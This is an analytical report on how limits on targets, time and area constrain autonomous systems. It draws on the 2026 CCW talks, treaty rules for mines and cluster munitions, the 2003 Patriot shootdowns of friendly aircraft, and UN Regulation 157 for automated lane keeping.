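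Pakistan's delegate worried that the judgement could replace control. A state could satisfy the paragraph by concluding in good faith that an attack would be lawful, even if it could not restrain the weapon afterwards. He distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, the ability to act. In the earlier example of the bus, the commander's care at nine o'clock would not help the civilian passengers at ten if she could no longer see the bus or stop the weapon.

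Ireland proposed that people should retain the capacity to give effect to their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore's delegate objected that this seemed to demand constant human control, which would contradict the idea of autonomy. The delegate also said such control would be impossible in air defence, where missiles arrive within seconds and a person has no time to intervene meaningfully. Finland shared the concern and added that every weapon has a point after which nobody can call off the attack, although an autonomous weapon's own software might still abort it.

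Norway's delegate answered that the Irish wording did not require constant control, only that people be able to apply a judgement to the weapon at the moment the law calls for one. This seems to answer much of Singapore's objection. An operator cannot review each shot from a ship's gun, but during a half-hour activation she can notice an approaching airliner and switch the gun off.

The harder case is a weapon that searches for hours beyond the range of its operator's radio. Norway's version would apparently rule out sending such a weapon wherever the law might require a new judgement during the flight. The United States proposed a weaker duty to monitor, redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement "to the extent feasible". A commander who had lost her radio link could say that intervening was not feasible. She would then rely mostly on the limits she had already set to protect against changed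 circumstances.

The same disagreement led to a dispute over word order. Earlier drafts referred to "human judgement and control", and the chair now proposed "control and human judgement". Israel supported the change because the older phrase might suggest ongoing human control of the weapon. Pakistan's delegate feared that "control" without "human" before it would suggest that a machine could control itself, when only people set the area, the duration and the target profile. Sri Lanka's delegate thought it would be harder to hold a commander liable for an algorithm's failure if control became a purely technical matter, since criminal liability for war crimes depends on a person's intent and knowledge.

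Delegates also disagreed about who may change a weapon's limits once it is active. The chair's wording barred substantial changes to mission parameters unless a human made or authorised them. Belgium's delegate pointed out that this could be any human, even a manufacturer's employee approving a change the weapon had proposed, and he wanted it to be someone operating the system. Israel wanted to bar only changes that violated the law of armed conflict, since a system might lawfully update itself within technical limits that people had set beforehand. But under Israel's version, a weapon could enlarge its own search area as long as the resulting strikes were lawful, and the commander would no longer know which area she had to assess.

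### The September report

Robert in den Bosch circulated a revised draft on 3 September. According to that day's United Nations transcript, he had removed a paragraph on making, acquiring and transferring weapons that cannot comply with the law because some states rejected the word "shall" as sounding like a treaty, and he feared that "should" would weaken duties they already had. Switzerland described the revised text as the minimum it could accept, and Austria regretted the deletion.

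The group adopted its final report by consensus early on 5 September, after stopping the clock the previous evening. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and others had insisted on weakening widely supported provisions. The adopted version dropped references to the design and development of the weapons, to ethical considerations, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The report still affirmed that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement, and it restricted systems that cannot comply.

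The loss of predictability from the report matters for the limits because commanders use limits to make a weapon's effects foreseeable. But In den Bosch told the United Nations meeting the following week that the report still required people to be able to understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects in different circumstances.

Neither his presentation nor Human Rights Watch's account gives the adopted wording of the limits on targets, time and area, so whether they survived can only be inferred from the last days of debate. On 3 September he described the paragraph of measures as essentially the language of the 2023 report, with clarifications to make it workable. That report named target types, duration, area and scale, so those four limits probably survived. The report did not mention the number of engagements.

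| Limit | December 2025 draft | Chair's wording, early September 2026 | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types of target | Included | Included | Probably kept |
| Duration and geographical scope | Included | Included | Probably kept |
| Number of engagements | Included | Removed | No evidence that it returned |
| Military objects only | Included | Removed | No evidence that it returned |
| No major change of mission by the system | Included | Included, unless a human authorises the change | Still in the text on the last day |
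| Deactivation | Included | Included | Wording uncertain |

The evidence on the mission-change provision comes from Türkiye's statement in the United Nations transcript of the last day. The Turkish delegate accepted the provision on the understanding that a weapon could still act autonomously within parameters a human had authorised, for example to navigate or protect itself. The delegate also said that the report created no new legal obligations and should not become the basis for a treaty.

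On the same day, in den Bosch recorded an understanding about which weapons the report covers. A weapon that chooses its own targets from a whole class, such as any tank in an area, counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system. A weapon sent against one particular tank company that planners have identified apparently does not, even if it picks out the individual tanks itself. Armed forces might therefore avoid the limits by describing a target group as specific. How easily they could do so will depend on how precisely planners have to identify the group.

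### The November conference

The report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva, from 16 to 21 November 2026. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating binding rules, 70 of them parties to the CCW. Those 70 were a majority of the parties, but the CCW decides by consensus, so a majority was not enough. Russia had told the preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that each state should decide how to exercise human control.

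The conference gave an expert group two years to develop an instrument. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the group will also recommend the instrument's legal form, which could be a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement, although the Secretary-General had wanted states to conclude a treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate a treaty. A month earlier, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had called for negotiations.

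Some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The change left open whether any limits the group agrees on will be binding. A binding protocol under the CCW could not be adopted if the United States or Russia objected, and both opposed binding rules in November.

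## Mines and sensor-guided shells with numerical limits in treaties

The Geneva drafts list kinds of limits but give no figures. Three older treaties set figures for weapons triggered by a victim or a sensor. Each figure applies to a narrow class of weapon, which probably made it easier to agree on than a figure for all autonomous weapons would be.

Hague Convention VIII of 1907 deals with naval mines that explode when a ship touches them. Article 1 forbids states to lay such mines unanchored unless the mines become harmless within an hour after their user loses control of them. The time limit thus replaces supervision once supervision ends. Anchored mines may stay active for longer but must become harmless if they break loose.

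The convention applies only if every country fighting in a war has joined it. According to the article *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, the convention has never strictly applied in any war since 1907, and it does not cover modern mines that sense a ship without touching it. The article still concludes that the convention influenced customary law on sea mines.

In 1996, states set numerical limits on land mines in Amended Protocol II to the CCW. UNODA's *CCW Amended Protocol II* explains that mines dropped by aircraft or fired by artillery must be able to self-destruct and self-deactivate. For anti-personnel mines, the protocol's Technical Annex allows no more than 10 per cent of activated mines to fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand to still function as a mine after 120 days.

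The same numbers apply to anti-personnel mines that soldiers lay by hand, unless the soldiers fence, mark and monitor the minefield, so a commander can choose between a time limit and a guarded area. The annex also let states delay compliance by up to nine years for mines they already had. Belarus invoked this provision in 2004, according to a Dutch government list of declarations. Anti-vehicle mines have no numerical standard. When states discussed tighter rules for them in 2006, a paper held by UNODA listed "active life" among the most controversial issues.

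The Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008 bans weapons that scatter explosive submunitions, or small bombs, over an area. Article 2(2)(c) exempts a munition that meets five conditions:

- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
- Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object.
- Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
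- Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

The Cluster Munition Coalition's *What is a cluster bomb?* says that a weapon meeting only four of the conditions is still illegal. The exemption suits artillery shells that release a few submunitions, each of which scans the ground below and fires at a vehicle that matches its target profile. These shells fit this report's definition of an autonomous weapon system. An ordinary cluster attack may release hundreds or many thousands of submunitions, according to the United Nations' *Convention on Cluster Munitions*.

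The limit on scale applies to each shell, so a battery that fires fifty shells with nine submunitions each can still release 450. The condition on targets is also weaker than the ICRC's. It requires each submunition to aim at one object but does not exclude civilian objects such as buses.

### How a mine keeps to a time limit

*Military Operations* (2002), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office, describes how American scatterable mines work. An electronic signal starts a timer as the mine leaves its dispenser. After landing, the mine tests its own circuits, and about one in 200 fails the test and blows itself up. The others stay active until something triggers them or their timers run out.

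Most systems can be set to four hours, 48 hours or 15 days. The mines begin to self-destruct when 80 per cent of that time has passed, which is after three hours and twelve minutes for the four-hour setting.

Self-destruction can fail because the timer, detonator and charge all have to work. Self-deactivation is a simpler backup. The mine needs battery power to function, and the battery runs down irreversibly within 120 days, even if a faulty timer has stopped the mine from destroying itself. Clearance teams still have to remove the explosive, but a footstep should no longer set it off.

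Both features are enforced limits. The soldier who launches the mines chooses a setting, but the mines then expire even if he forgets them, loses the map or wants them to last longer. A software login with an expiry date works similarly. Civilians still have to trust the manufacturer and the people who test the mines.

### A field of 10,000 mines

Suppose an aircraft scatters 10,000 anti-personnel mines, all of which arm themselves, and nobody triggers or removes any. The protocol allows up to 1,000 of them to remain after 30 days and up to 10 to still function after 120 days. If the timers leave the full 1,000, the batteries in at least 990 of those must run down by day 120.

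Multiplying the number of live mines by the days they stay live gives a rough measure of the danger. Out of 10,000 mines, the protocol allows at most all of them to be live for the first 30 days and 1,000 for the next 90, which makes 390,000 mine-days. If the last ten stayed live for the rest of a decade, they would add about 35,000. The same number of mines with neither self-destruction nor self-deactivation would produce 36.5 million mine-days if they all lasted ten years. Even at the highest permitted failure rates, the limits therefore cut mine-days by almost 99 per cent.

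### What clearance teams found in Kuwait

The US military told GAO that 99.99 per cent of its mines self-destruct, which would be far better than the protocol requires. It cited tests of almost 67,000 mines at a proving ground over 14 years. The programme office said the tests left no live mines.

American forces reported using about 118,000 self-destructing mines in the 1991 Gulf War. At the claimed failure rate, about 12 should have failed. A contractor that cleared one of seven sectors of the Kuwaiti battlefield reported finding 1,977. If both counts are right, at least 1.7 per cent of the mines used in the whole war failed.

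The Department of Defense told GAO that the contractor's data were unreliable. The contractor had reported 746 RAAM anti-tank mines, although US forces had fired only 432. GAO answered that the department had offered no alternative data and had used the contractor's figures in its own study. A department official who visited the clearance operation had also judged the records thorough and accurate. Nobody has resolved the discrepancy, but even without the RAAMs the contractor's count is 1,231 mines, about a hundred times the expected number.

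The Kuwaiti figures make the 99.99 per cent claim hard to believe, but 1.7 per cent is well below the 10 per cent allowed by the standard that states adopted five years later. Whether the mines would have met the 120-day standard depends on how many of the 1,977 could still function as mines, which nobody knows. If more than about 118 (6 per cent) could, the failure rate would have exceeded one in a thousand. Clearance workers treated the mines as dangerous and believed they had seen some explode by themselves over a year after the war, possibly because of the desert heat. Such an explosion would not prove that a mine's battery still worked.

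Later tests also found faults. In 2000, an Army study put the dud rate for RAAMs at over 7 per cent with short timers and over 10 per cent with long ones. In a test of another system, Volcano, 66 of 564 mines failed. Not every failure leaves a dangerous mine. GAO's partial breakdown of the 66 lists 24 that never armed, six that exploded early, one that exploded late and one hazardous dud.

The Army's 1998 field manual said that 2 to 5 per cent of scatterable mines fail to self-destruct as intended. Army manuals also warned that the mines become less reliable on sand, snow, hillsides and hard surfaces.

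| Source of the rate | What it measures | Rate | Mines in a field of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol, 30 days | Failed to self-destruct | Up to 10% | Up to 1,000 |
| Protocol, 120 days | Still function as mines | Up to 0.1% | Up to 10 |
| US military's claim to GAO | Failed to self-destruct | 0.01% | 1 |
| Army field manual, 1998 | Failed to self-destruct | 2–5% | 200–500 |
| Kuwait clearance | Unexploded mines found | At least 1.7% | At least 170 |
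| Army study of RAAMs, 2000 | Duds of any kind | Over 7% to over 10% | Over 700 to over 1,000 |

The Washington Times (2020) reported an even stronger claim from Pentagon officials, that an anti-personnel mine has a 6 in 1 million chance of remaining active past its set time. Testing 67,000 mines without finding a live one is good evidence, but by a standard statistical rule it shows with 95 per cent confidence only that the true rate is below about 1 in 22,000. Supporting the Pentagon's figure with the same confidence would take about 500,000 tests without a failure.

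The time limit also did not help anyone locate the mines. According to an Army report that GAO cites, the Air Force flew more than 35 missions with Gator mines, a type that aircraft scatter, without reporting or recording them. American troops then drove through Gator minefields they did not know existed. The timers could limit the danger without the user's help, but commanders needed records to avoid the mines, and investigators would have needed those records to find out who had laid a particular minefield.

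### Why most states banned the mines anyway

In 1997, more than 120 countries signed the Mine Ban Treaty, also called the Ottawa Convention. It prohibits all anti-personnel mines, including those that self-destruct, but not anti-vehicle mines. Its preamble, reprinted in the National Academies' *The Ottawa Convention and Amended Protocol II*, says that anti-personnel mines "kill or maim hundreds of people every week", mostly civilians, and have severe consequences for years after soldiers lay them.

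A time limit reduces the danger from a mine in later years, but not while the mine is active. Even if its 15-day timer works, a child can set it off as easily as a soldier on any of those days. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people rests on a similar objection. The protocol's percentages also count only activated mines. In tests of Gators, 5 per cent of the anti-personnel mines that survived landing did not arm, and a farmer who finds such a mine cannot know that it is harmless.

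A complete ban is also easier to check. An inspector who finds anti-personnel mines in an army's stockpile knows that the army has broken the rule, without having to test thousands of timers. According to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), 94 countries have finished destroying their stocks, a total of more than 55 million mines.

Supporters of self-deactivating mines reply that the lasting harm comes from mines that do not deactivate themselves. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Policy on Landmines* (2020) argues that mines which reliably expire pose no long-term hazard, and that they help a small force slow a larger one or steer it into the defenders' fire. The calculation for 10,000 mines supports much of the argument about long-term harm, even at failure rates far higher than the Pentagon's, but expiry does not protect people who enter the minefield while the mines are active.

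The Gulf War offers little evidence of the mines' military benefit. The armed services gave GAO no reports that the 118,000 mines caused enemy casualties, damaged equipment or restricted movement. But mines can succeed by keeping an enemy away, and an attack that never takes place may go unnoticed or unrecorded.

### Withdrawals from the ban

Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland left the Mine Ban Treaty in 2025 and 2026, citing the threat from Russia. They were the first states to leave it, according to Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel*. Poland's exit took effect on 20 February 2026. Prime Minister Donald Tusk said Poland could mine its eastern border within 48 hours if a threat arose, according to Mail.ru's *СМИ*, which cites Reuters.

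Withdrawal from the treaty normally takes effect after six months, but a country at war when the six months end remains bound until the conflict is over. Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it would instead "suspend" the treaty, which Human Rights Watch considers unlawful. Ukraine has since made and used new anti-personnel mines, including some that drones deliver. Mediafax's *O armă interzisă de zeci de ani revine în Europa* reports that Roman Kostenko, a senior Ukrainian parliamentarian, argued that his country could not stay bound by rules when its enemy had no restrictions.

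Other states have instead joined the treaty. Lebanon did so on 1 May 2026, during an armed conflict, according to Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty* (2026), and the treaty now has 162 parties. Mines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020.

The five states that left remain parties to Amended Protocol II, so its numerical limits still apply to them. But the protocol lets them lay long-lasting mines by hand in fenced and monitored areas. Finland's army says it would place mines responsibly, map them precisely and plan their clearance. Those safeguards depend on soldiers keeping good records in combat, which American forces failed to do with their Gator mines in 1991.

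### The American reversals

The United States never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, and its own limits on anti-personnel mines have changed repeatedly. The Stimson Center's *Biden's Disturbing Legacy on Landmines* recounts that President Obama restricted their use to the Korean Peninsula in 2014 and that the Trump administration lifted the restriction in 2020. President Biden restored it in 2022.

In December 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth lifted it again. The interim policy in his memorandum (Department of War, 2025) sets no geographic limits and leaves the decision to use mines to senior regional commanders. Hegseth asked officials to recommend a permanent policy within 90 days.

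Both the 2020 policy and the 2025 memorandum kept the limit on duration, requiring every activated mine to self-destruct within 30 days and to have a backup self-deactivation feature. This is stricter than the protocol because it covers anti-tank mines and all mines that soldiers lay by hand. A new administration can change where commanders may use mines by signing a document, but removing the timers would mean buying different mines and would undermine the argument that American mines are safe enough to keep.

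In March 2026, images from a village near Shiraz in Iran appeared to show American Gator anti-tank mines. CBS News' *U.S. appears to drop anti-tank mines in Iranian village near Shiraz* could not independently verify the images, but Iranian state television said the devices had killed several people. One man reportedly died after picking up a mine that had landed near his car, according to Common Dreams' *'Heinous Weapons'*. If the mines were Gators, the Mine Ban Treaty does not cover them, and their self-destruct timers could not protect someone who handled one before the time ran out.

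## Patriot missile batteries in Iraq, 2003

The Patriot batteries that the US Army took to the Iraq war in 2003 had limits on what they could fire at and, unlike scattered mines, crews watching them. Even so, Patriot missiles destroyed two friendly aircraft within two weeks and killed three airmen. A Patriot battery is a set of ground-based missile launchers with a radar and a computer. The computer tracks objects in the sky, classifies them and shows the crew which ones match its description of a threat.

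The batteries' formal limits were fairly tight. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, their role was to stop ballistic missiles. They had no assigned role against aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. They also protected designated areas. In Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, a US military spokeswoman said that the batteries had not fired at six Iraqi missiles because of where the missiles would probably land.

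Commanders had therefore limited the type of target, the area and the role, and crews supervised the batteries. In the first of the two losses, the crew decided to launch, so the battery was not strictly an autonomous weapon system at that moment. But the computer had picked out the target and labelled it hostile.

### The loss of Tornado ZG710

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, the second of two British Tornado jets returning from Iraq was beginning its descent towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry, a Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when their radar showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for them. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The battery sent an identification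 query and got no answer, and the crew fired, as the rules of engagement allowed them to do in self-defence. The missile killed both men in the Tornado.

The computer recognised hostile missiles by their flight profile and other features, including the lack of a reply to the query. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they drew on the many types available worldwide, and a Tornado descending towards its base fitted them. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

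Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment automatically answers queries from friendly forces. The Tornado's encrypted IFF, Mode 4, had passed a ground check, but investigators found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. A Mode 4 reply would have prevented the attack. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted version, Mode 1, but the battery did not have the codes. A power failure might have disabled both modes, but the inquiry judged that the missing codes made the accident more likely.

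Poor communications may explain why the codes were missing. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio, through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery worked largely alone, not that it chose its own targets. With a fuller picture of the airspace, the crew would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly even without an IFF reply.

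Waiting would probably have saved the aircraft too, because the computer would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But Patriot crews had learned in training to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. Their training had focused on generic threats, not on Iraq's weapons or how to recognise a false alarm.

The Tornado's pilot had followed the published speeds and heights for returning to base. The planners who wrote those procedures had not accounted for the location of the Patriot batteries or the range of their missiles. There was a separate procedure for aircraft whose IFF had failed, but the crew did not know that theirs had failed.

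American investigators found no negligence by the Patriot crew, and nobody faced charges or discipline, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry attributed the loss partly to criteria, rules and training that people outside the crew had chosen, but the published summary does not name those people.

### The loss of an F/A-18

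On 2 April, a US Navy F/A-18 went down near Karbala in central Iraq after a Patriot battery locked on to it, CBS News reported. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died. Military investigators found that two batteries had mistaken the jet for an incoming Iraqi missile and that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. The investigators did not publish which procedures the soldiers violated or why both batteries misidentified the jet. Their summary took more than 20 months to appear, according to *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004). White's father, a former combat pilot, said he did not hold the soldiers responsible.

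The Defense Science Board reported that the Patriot system classified one of the two aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. The Tornado was classified as an anti-radiation missile, so the F/A-18 was presumably classified as a ballistic missile. Broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles therefore cannot explain both losses. If both batteries ran the same software, they shared its faults, which made the second battery a poor check on the first.

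### Why most alarms can be false

Over 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or individual flights, and the Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board described this as a ratio of 4,000 friendly aircraft to each enemy missile, though these counts give about 4,600.

When friendly objects are this common, even an accurate system can produce mostly false alarms. The share of alarms that are false is

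$W = \dfrac{F \times e}{F \times e + H \times s}$

where $F$ is the number of friendly flights, $e$ is the chance that the system mistakes one for a missile, $H$ is the number of hostile missiles, and $s$ is the chance that it recognises a real one. The following table uses 41,000 flights and nine missiles and assumes that the system recognises every missile. The error rates are invented.

| Chance of mistaking a friendly flight for a missile | False alarms | Real missiles | Share of alarms that are false |
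|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 410 | 9 | 98% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 9 | 82% |
| 1 in 4,556 | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 9 | 31% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.41 | 9 | 4% |

Even an error rate of one in a thousand would make four alarms in five false. An alarm is more likely to be true than false only if the error rate is below nine in 41,000. This calculation shows how far a supervisor can trust a single alarm, whereas the earlier one gave the expected number of wrongful strikes per launch.

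If the same system, with an error rate of one in a thousand, faced 500 missiles and only 500 friendly flights, it would produce 500 true alarms and, on average, half a false alarm. A crew that trusted every alarm would be right 99.9 per cent of the time. The Defense Science Board accepted that heavy missile attack would require largely automatic operation and trust in the software, but found them poorly suited to conditions in Iraq.

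Patriot batteries in Iraq mistakenly shot down two aircraft in 41,000 sorties, a very low error rate of about one in 20,000. But those two aircraft made up 18 per cent of the batteries' eleven known engagements. There may have been many more false alarms, because the losses do not include any that the crews dismissed.

The board put the possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions, since 41,000 sorties and 60 Patriot units make about 2.5 million combinations. This figure is rough because many sorties never came near a Patriot battery, while one battery could track the same aircraft several times. With 2.5 million observations, an error rate of one in a million would produce two or three mistakes.

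The number of enemy missiles is also open to dispute, because the figure of nine includes only those the batteries engaged. An Army report documented 23 Iraqi launches, according to *Patriot hype patriot reality* (2003). Using that count would lower the ratio to about 1,800 to 1, but with an error rate of one in a thousand, 64 per cent of alarms would still be false.

The problem may have been even worse for anti-radiation missiles. The military spokeswoman told Arms Control Today that Iraq had fired two types of missile, some rockets and a cruise missile at coalition forces and Kuwait, but she named no anti-radiation missiles. If her list was complete, $H$ was zero, and every alarm for an anti-radiation missile was false, no matter how accurate the system was.

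The crews could not simply ignore their alarms. A misclassified aircraft had the same symbol as a real missile, and the crews could have died if they hesitated over a real one. Commanders also worried that ballistic missiles might carry chemical warheads. People could best correct the problem before the batteries went into operation, when they had more than a minute to think.

### Separating the causes

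The limit on target type was flawed because its criteria were too broad. The rules allowed fire at anti-radiation missiles, but the computer could identify them only by how they flew, and a descending Tornado met the criteria. Tighter criteria would have excluded more aircraft, at some risk of missing an unusual missile.

The crowded sky made any such fault more dangerous. Limiting the area did not help much, because friendly aircraft had to fly through it to reach their bases. The board recommended safe return corridors for them. It also wanted the Army to fix Mode 4, which had performed poorly in many training exercises before the war.

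Training crews to trust the system weakened supervision. The board proposed giving operators more involvement and control, along with new software, displays and training. But a more sceptical crew would have needed something to check the alarm against. The Tornado's IFF sent no reply, and the crew had no wide view of the airspace. They could have waited for the classification to change, but that would have been dangerous if the missile had been real.

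The crew's supervision and the limit on target type both depended on the same computer. When the computer misclassified the Tornado, the limit no longer protected the aircraft, and the crew had a false reason to fire. A supervisor is a much better safeguard if she has information from another source, such as a data link to headquarters or an air traffic controller.

The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened their areas. The board judged eight of those engagements successful and the ninth probably so, and none of the missiles caused damage or loss of life. This success does not show that anyone controlled what else the batteries hit. A commander might reasonably have accepted a small risk to friendly aircraft in exchange for this protection, but she could have made that choice only if somebody had estimated the risk for the sky over Iraq, where friendly aircraft vastly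 outnumbered missiles.

### What the person setting limits must know

The Patriot losses support the view that anyone who sets limits must know what will be inside them for as long as they apply. The ICRC similarly says that users of autonomous weapons must account for all reasonably foreseeable and relevant changes between activation and strike.

The operator cannot know every object in advance, but she needs to know what kinds of object will be there, roughly how many of each, how they will look to the sensors and how all this might change. This is easy to learn for a ship's gun on an empty sea, but for a battery near a busy air base it includes the flight paths of hundreds of aircraft and the possibility that some will not answer an IFF query.

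The coalition had most of this information. It planned the flights, knew where its batteries were, and had seen Mode 4 fail in exercises. But the criteria covered missiles from around the world, the flight procedures did not allow for the batteries, and the crew that fired had only a relayed radio connection to headquarters. An organisation therefore has to pass on what it can foresee a system encountering to the people who set the system's limits, and give those who supervise the system a way to learn of changes.

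Limits can also make a system's surroundings more predictable. A safe return corridor, for example, keeps friendly aircraft on known routes, much as a fence keeps civilians out of a minefield. It works only if pilots can stay in the corridor and the batteries have its location.

### Whether a system can notice a change and stop

The person setting the limits might not need to foresee as much if sensors can detect a change in the surroundings and suspend the weapon. Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina (2026), of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), raise this possibility in *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS*, where they describe a strike on air-defence launchers in a city. They ask whether an autonomous weapon could detect changing conditions and abort, which parameters would decide this, and how far it would rely on human input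 after launch.

The compendium's 43 scenarios are meant to prompt discussion and come without answers, according to UNIDIR's *Navigating international humanitarian law in the age of autonomy* (2026). UNODA reports that UNIDIR offered delegates four workshops on them during the last session of the Geneva talks.

The loss of the Tornado partly supports the idea. Software can detect that a battery has no Mode 1 codes or no direct link to headquarters. A rule could have barred the battery from firing at supposed anti-radiation missiles until it had both, which would probably have saved the aircraft. The battery would have been defenceless against real anti-radiation missiles in the meantime, but Iraq does not seem to have fired any.

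Automatic suspension would have been less useful for dealing with crowded airspace. Friendly aircraft had been there from the start, so there was no change to detect. Suspension would also have depended on evidence from the same radar and software that mistook a Tornado for a missile. A misclassified aircraft appears on the screen as an ordinary threat, just as hostile text can look like ordinary work to an AI agent.

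Suspension reduces how much people have to foresee, but someone must still decide beforehand which changes should stop the weapon. In another scenario, about fighters in contested airspace, Persi Paoli and colleagues include airliners whose transponders work only intermittently. A designer who foresees this can make the weapon hold fire when a signal drops out. Without that foresight, the designer may write criteria that treat a missing signal as a sign of hostility, as the Patriot's did.

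Suspending a defensive weapon can be as dangerous as letting it fire. In one of the UNIDIR scenarios, fast drones approach an air base while allied data feeds conflict and electronic spoofing creates false or duplicate tracks. If the defences shut down when the data became confused, an enemy could cause that confusion just before attacking.

Real attacks can be just as confusing. Ryan reports in *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered* that Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15E fighters in March 2026, during attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely. US Central Command said the cause was still under investigation, so automation may have played no part. But a rule that stopped the defences whenever the airspace became confusing might have left Kuwait exposed during the attack.

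Suspending a weapon does less harm when it is searching for a target, because its user usually loses only a chance to attack. An automated car can also stop when it leaves the conditions it was designed for, though stopping on a motorway is itself dangerous.

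## Automated cars confined to certain roads, speeds and weather

An automated car's "operational design domain" is the set of conditions it was designed for. The term comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018), an engineering standard better known as J3016. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) reproduces the definition, which covers limits on weather, geography, time of day, traffic and type of road. One example in Standardland's *ODD* is a driverless vehicle that works only within a mapped area, in daylight, and at no more than 25 miles per hour.

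J3016 also sorts automation into levels. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road the whole time. A level 3 system does all the driving inside its domain and may prompt a person to take over when it has to leave that domain. A level 4 system does not need a person to take over, because it can bring itself to a safe stop. The standard imposes no requirements, so the manufacturer defines the domain, and whether anyone checks it depends on the regulator.

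A domain works as a limit only if the car detects when it is about to leave that domain. Under safety guidance from the University of York, a vehicle should detect when its conditions no longer hold and then either hand control to a person or reach a safe state by itself. Some boundaries are easy to detect, since a map and a satellite position show where the motorway ends and a clock shows when night falls. Bad weather is harder because the cameras that must detect heavy rain are often the ones it blinds.

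### The United Nations rule for motorways

UN Regulation 157 sets legal limits on the roads and speeds for which automated lane keeping systems can be approved. These systems steer, accelerate and brake on a motorway while the driver does something else. The regulation took effect on 22 January 2021, according to the United Nations treaty record, and at first allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h, which in practice limited the systems to traffic jams. In June 2022 the responsible UN forum adopted an amendment that raised the limit to 130 km/h, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022). The new limit applied from 4 January 2023.

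The amended *UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023) kept the original restriction on roads. The system will switch on only where pedestrians and cyclists are prohibited and a physical barrier separates the two directions of traffic, so the limit is enforced rather than advisory.

For speeds above 60 km/h the amendment added conditions. The car must be able to change lanes by itself during an emergency stop, so that it can reach the hard shoulder instead of halting in a fast lane. It must also see further ahead. The distance a car needs in order to stop is

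$D = vt + \dfrac{v^2}{2a}$

where $v$ is its speed, $t$ is the time before it starts to brake, and $a$ is its deceleration. The regulation assumes a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared. Subtracting the braking distance from the required detection range gives the time the car has to recognise an obstacle and react.

| Top speed (km/h) | Required detection range (m) | Braking distance (m) | Time left to react (s) |
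|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 46 | 28 | 1.1 |
| 80 | 60 | 49 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 90 | 77 | 0.5 |
| 130 | 150 | 130 | 0.5 |

The top speed slightly more than doubled, but the required range more than tripled, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. Even so, the margin for reacting is only about half as long at 130 km/h as at 60. Half a second may be plenty for a computer that recognises the obstacle at once, but it leaves little time for one that first misclassifies a stationary lorry as a bridge.

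The maximum speed also depends on the weather, since the car must slow down when it cannot see as far or brake as hard as assumed in the table. If a wet road cut its deceleration to 3 metres per second squared, a car with a range of 150 metres and a reaction time of half a second could drive at no more than about 103 km/h.

Regulators have since narrowed part of the wider domain. A car changing lanes has to allow for vehicles approaching from behind that its sensors cannot yet see. The 2023 text let the car assume that these vehicles were travelling at no more than 160 km/h, which is not a safe assumption on German motorways without a speed limit. A supplement proposed in April 2025 and since adopted restricts routine lane changes to roads where the car can assess and handle the speed of approaching traffic, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025).

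### One exit, step by step

A car might be driving itself along a motorway at 130 km/h while the woman in the driver's seat watches a film on the dashboard screen. If the car's map shows that the motorway ends ahead, Regulation 157 requires the car to ask her to take over early enough that it could still stop before the end if she never responded.

1. The car shows a warning with a sound or a vibration and switches off the film.
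2. After four seconds at most, and 144 metres further on, the warning becomes more urgent and includes a vibration.
3. If the driver takes the wheel, the car checks that she is attentive, for example that she is looking at the road, and then the system switches off.
4. If she does not respond, the car may begin an emergency stop no sooner than ten seconds after the first warning. By then it has covered 361 metres, unless it has slowed down.
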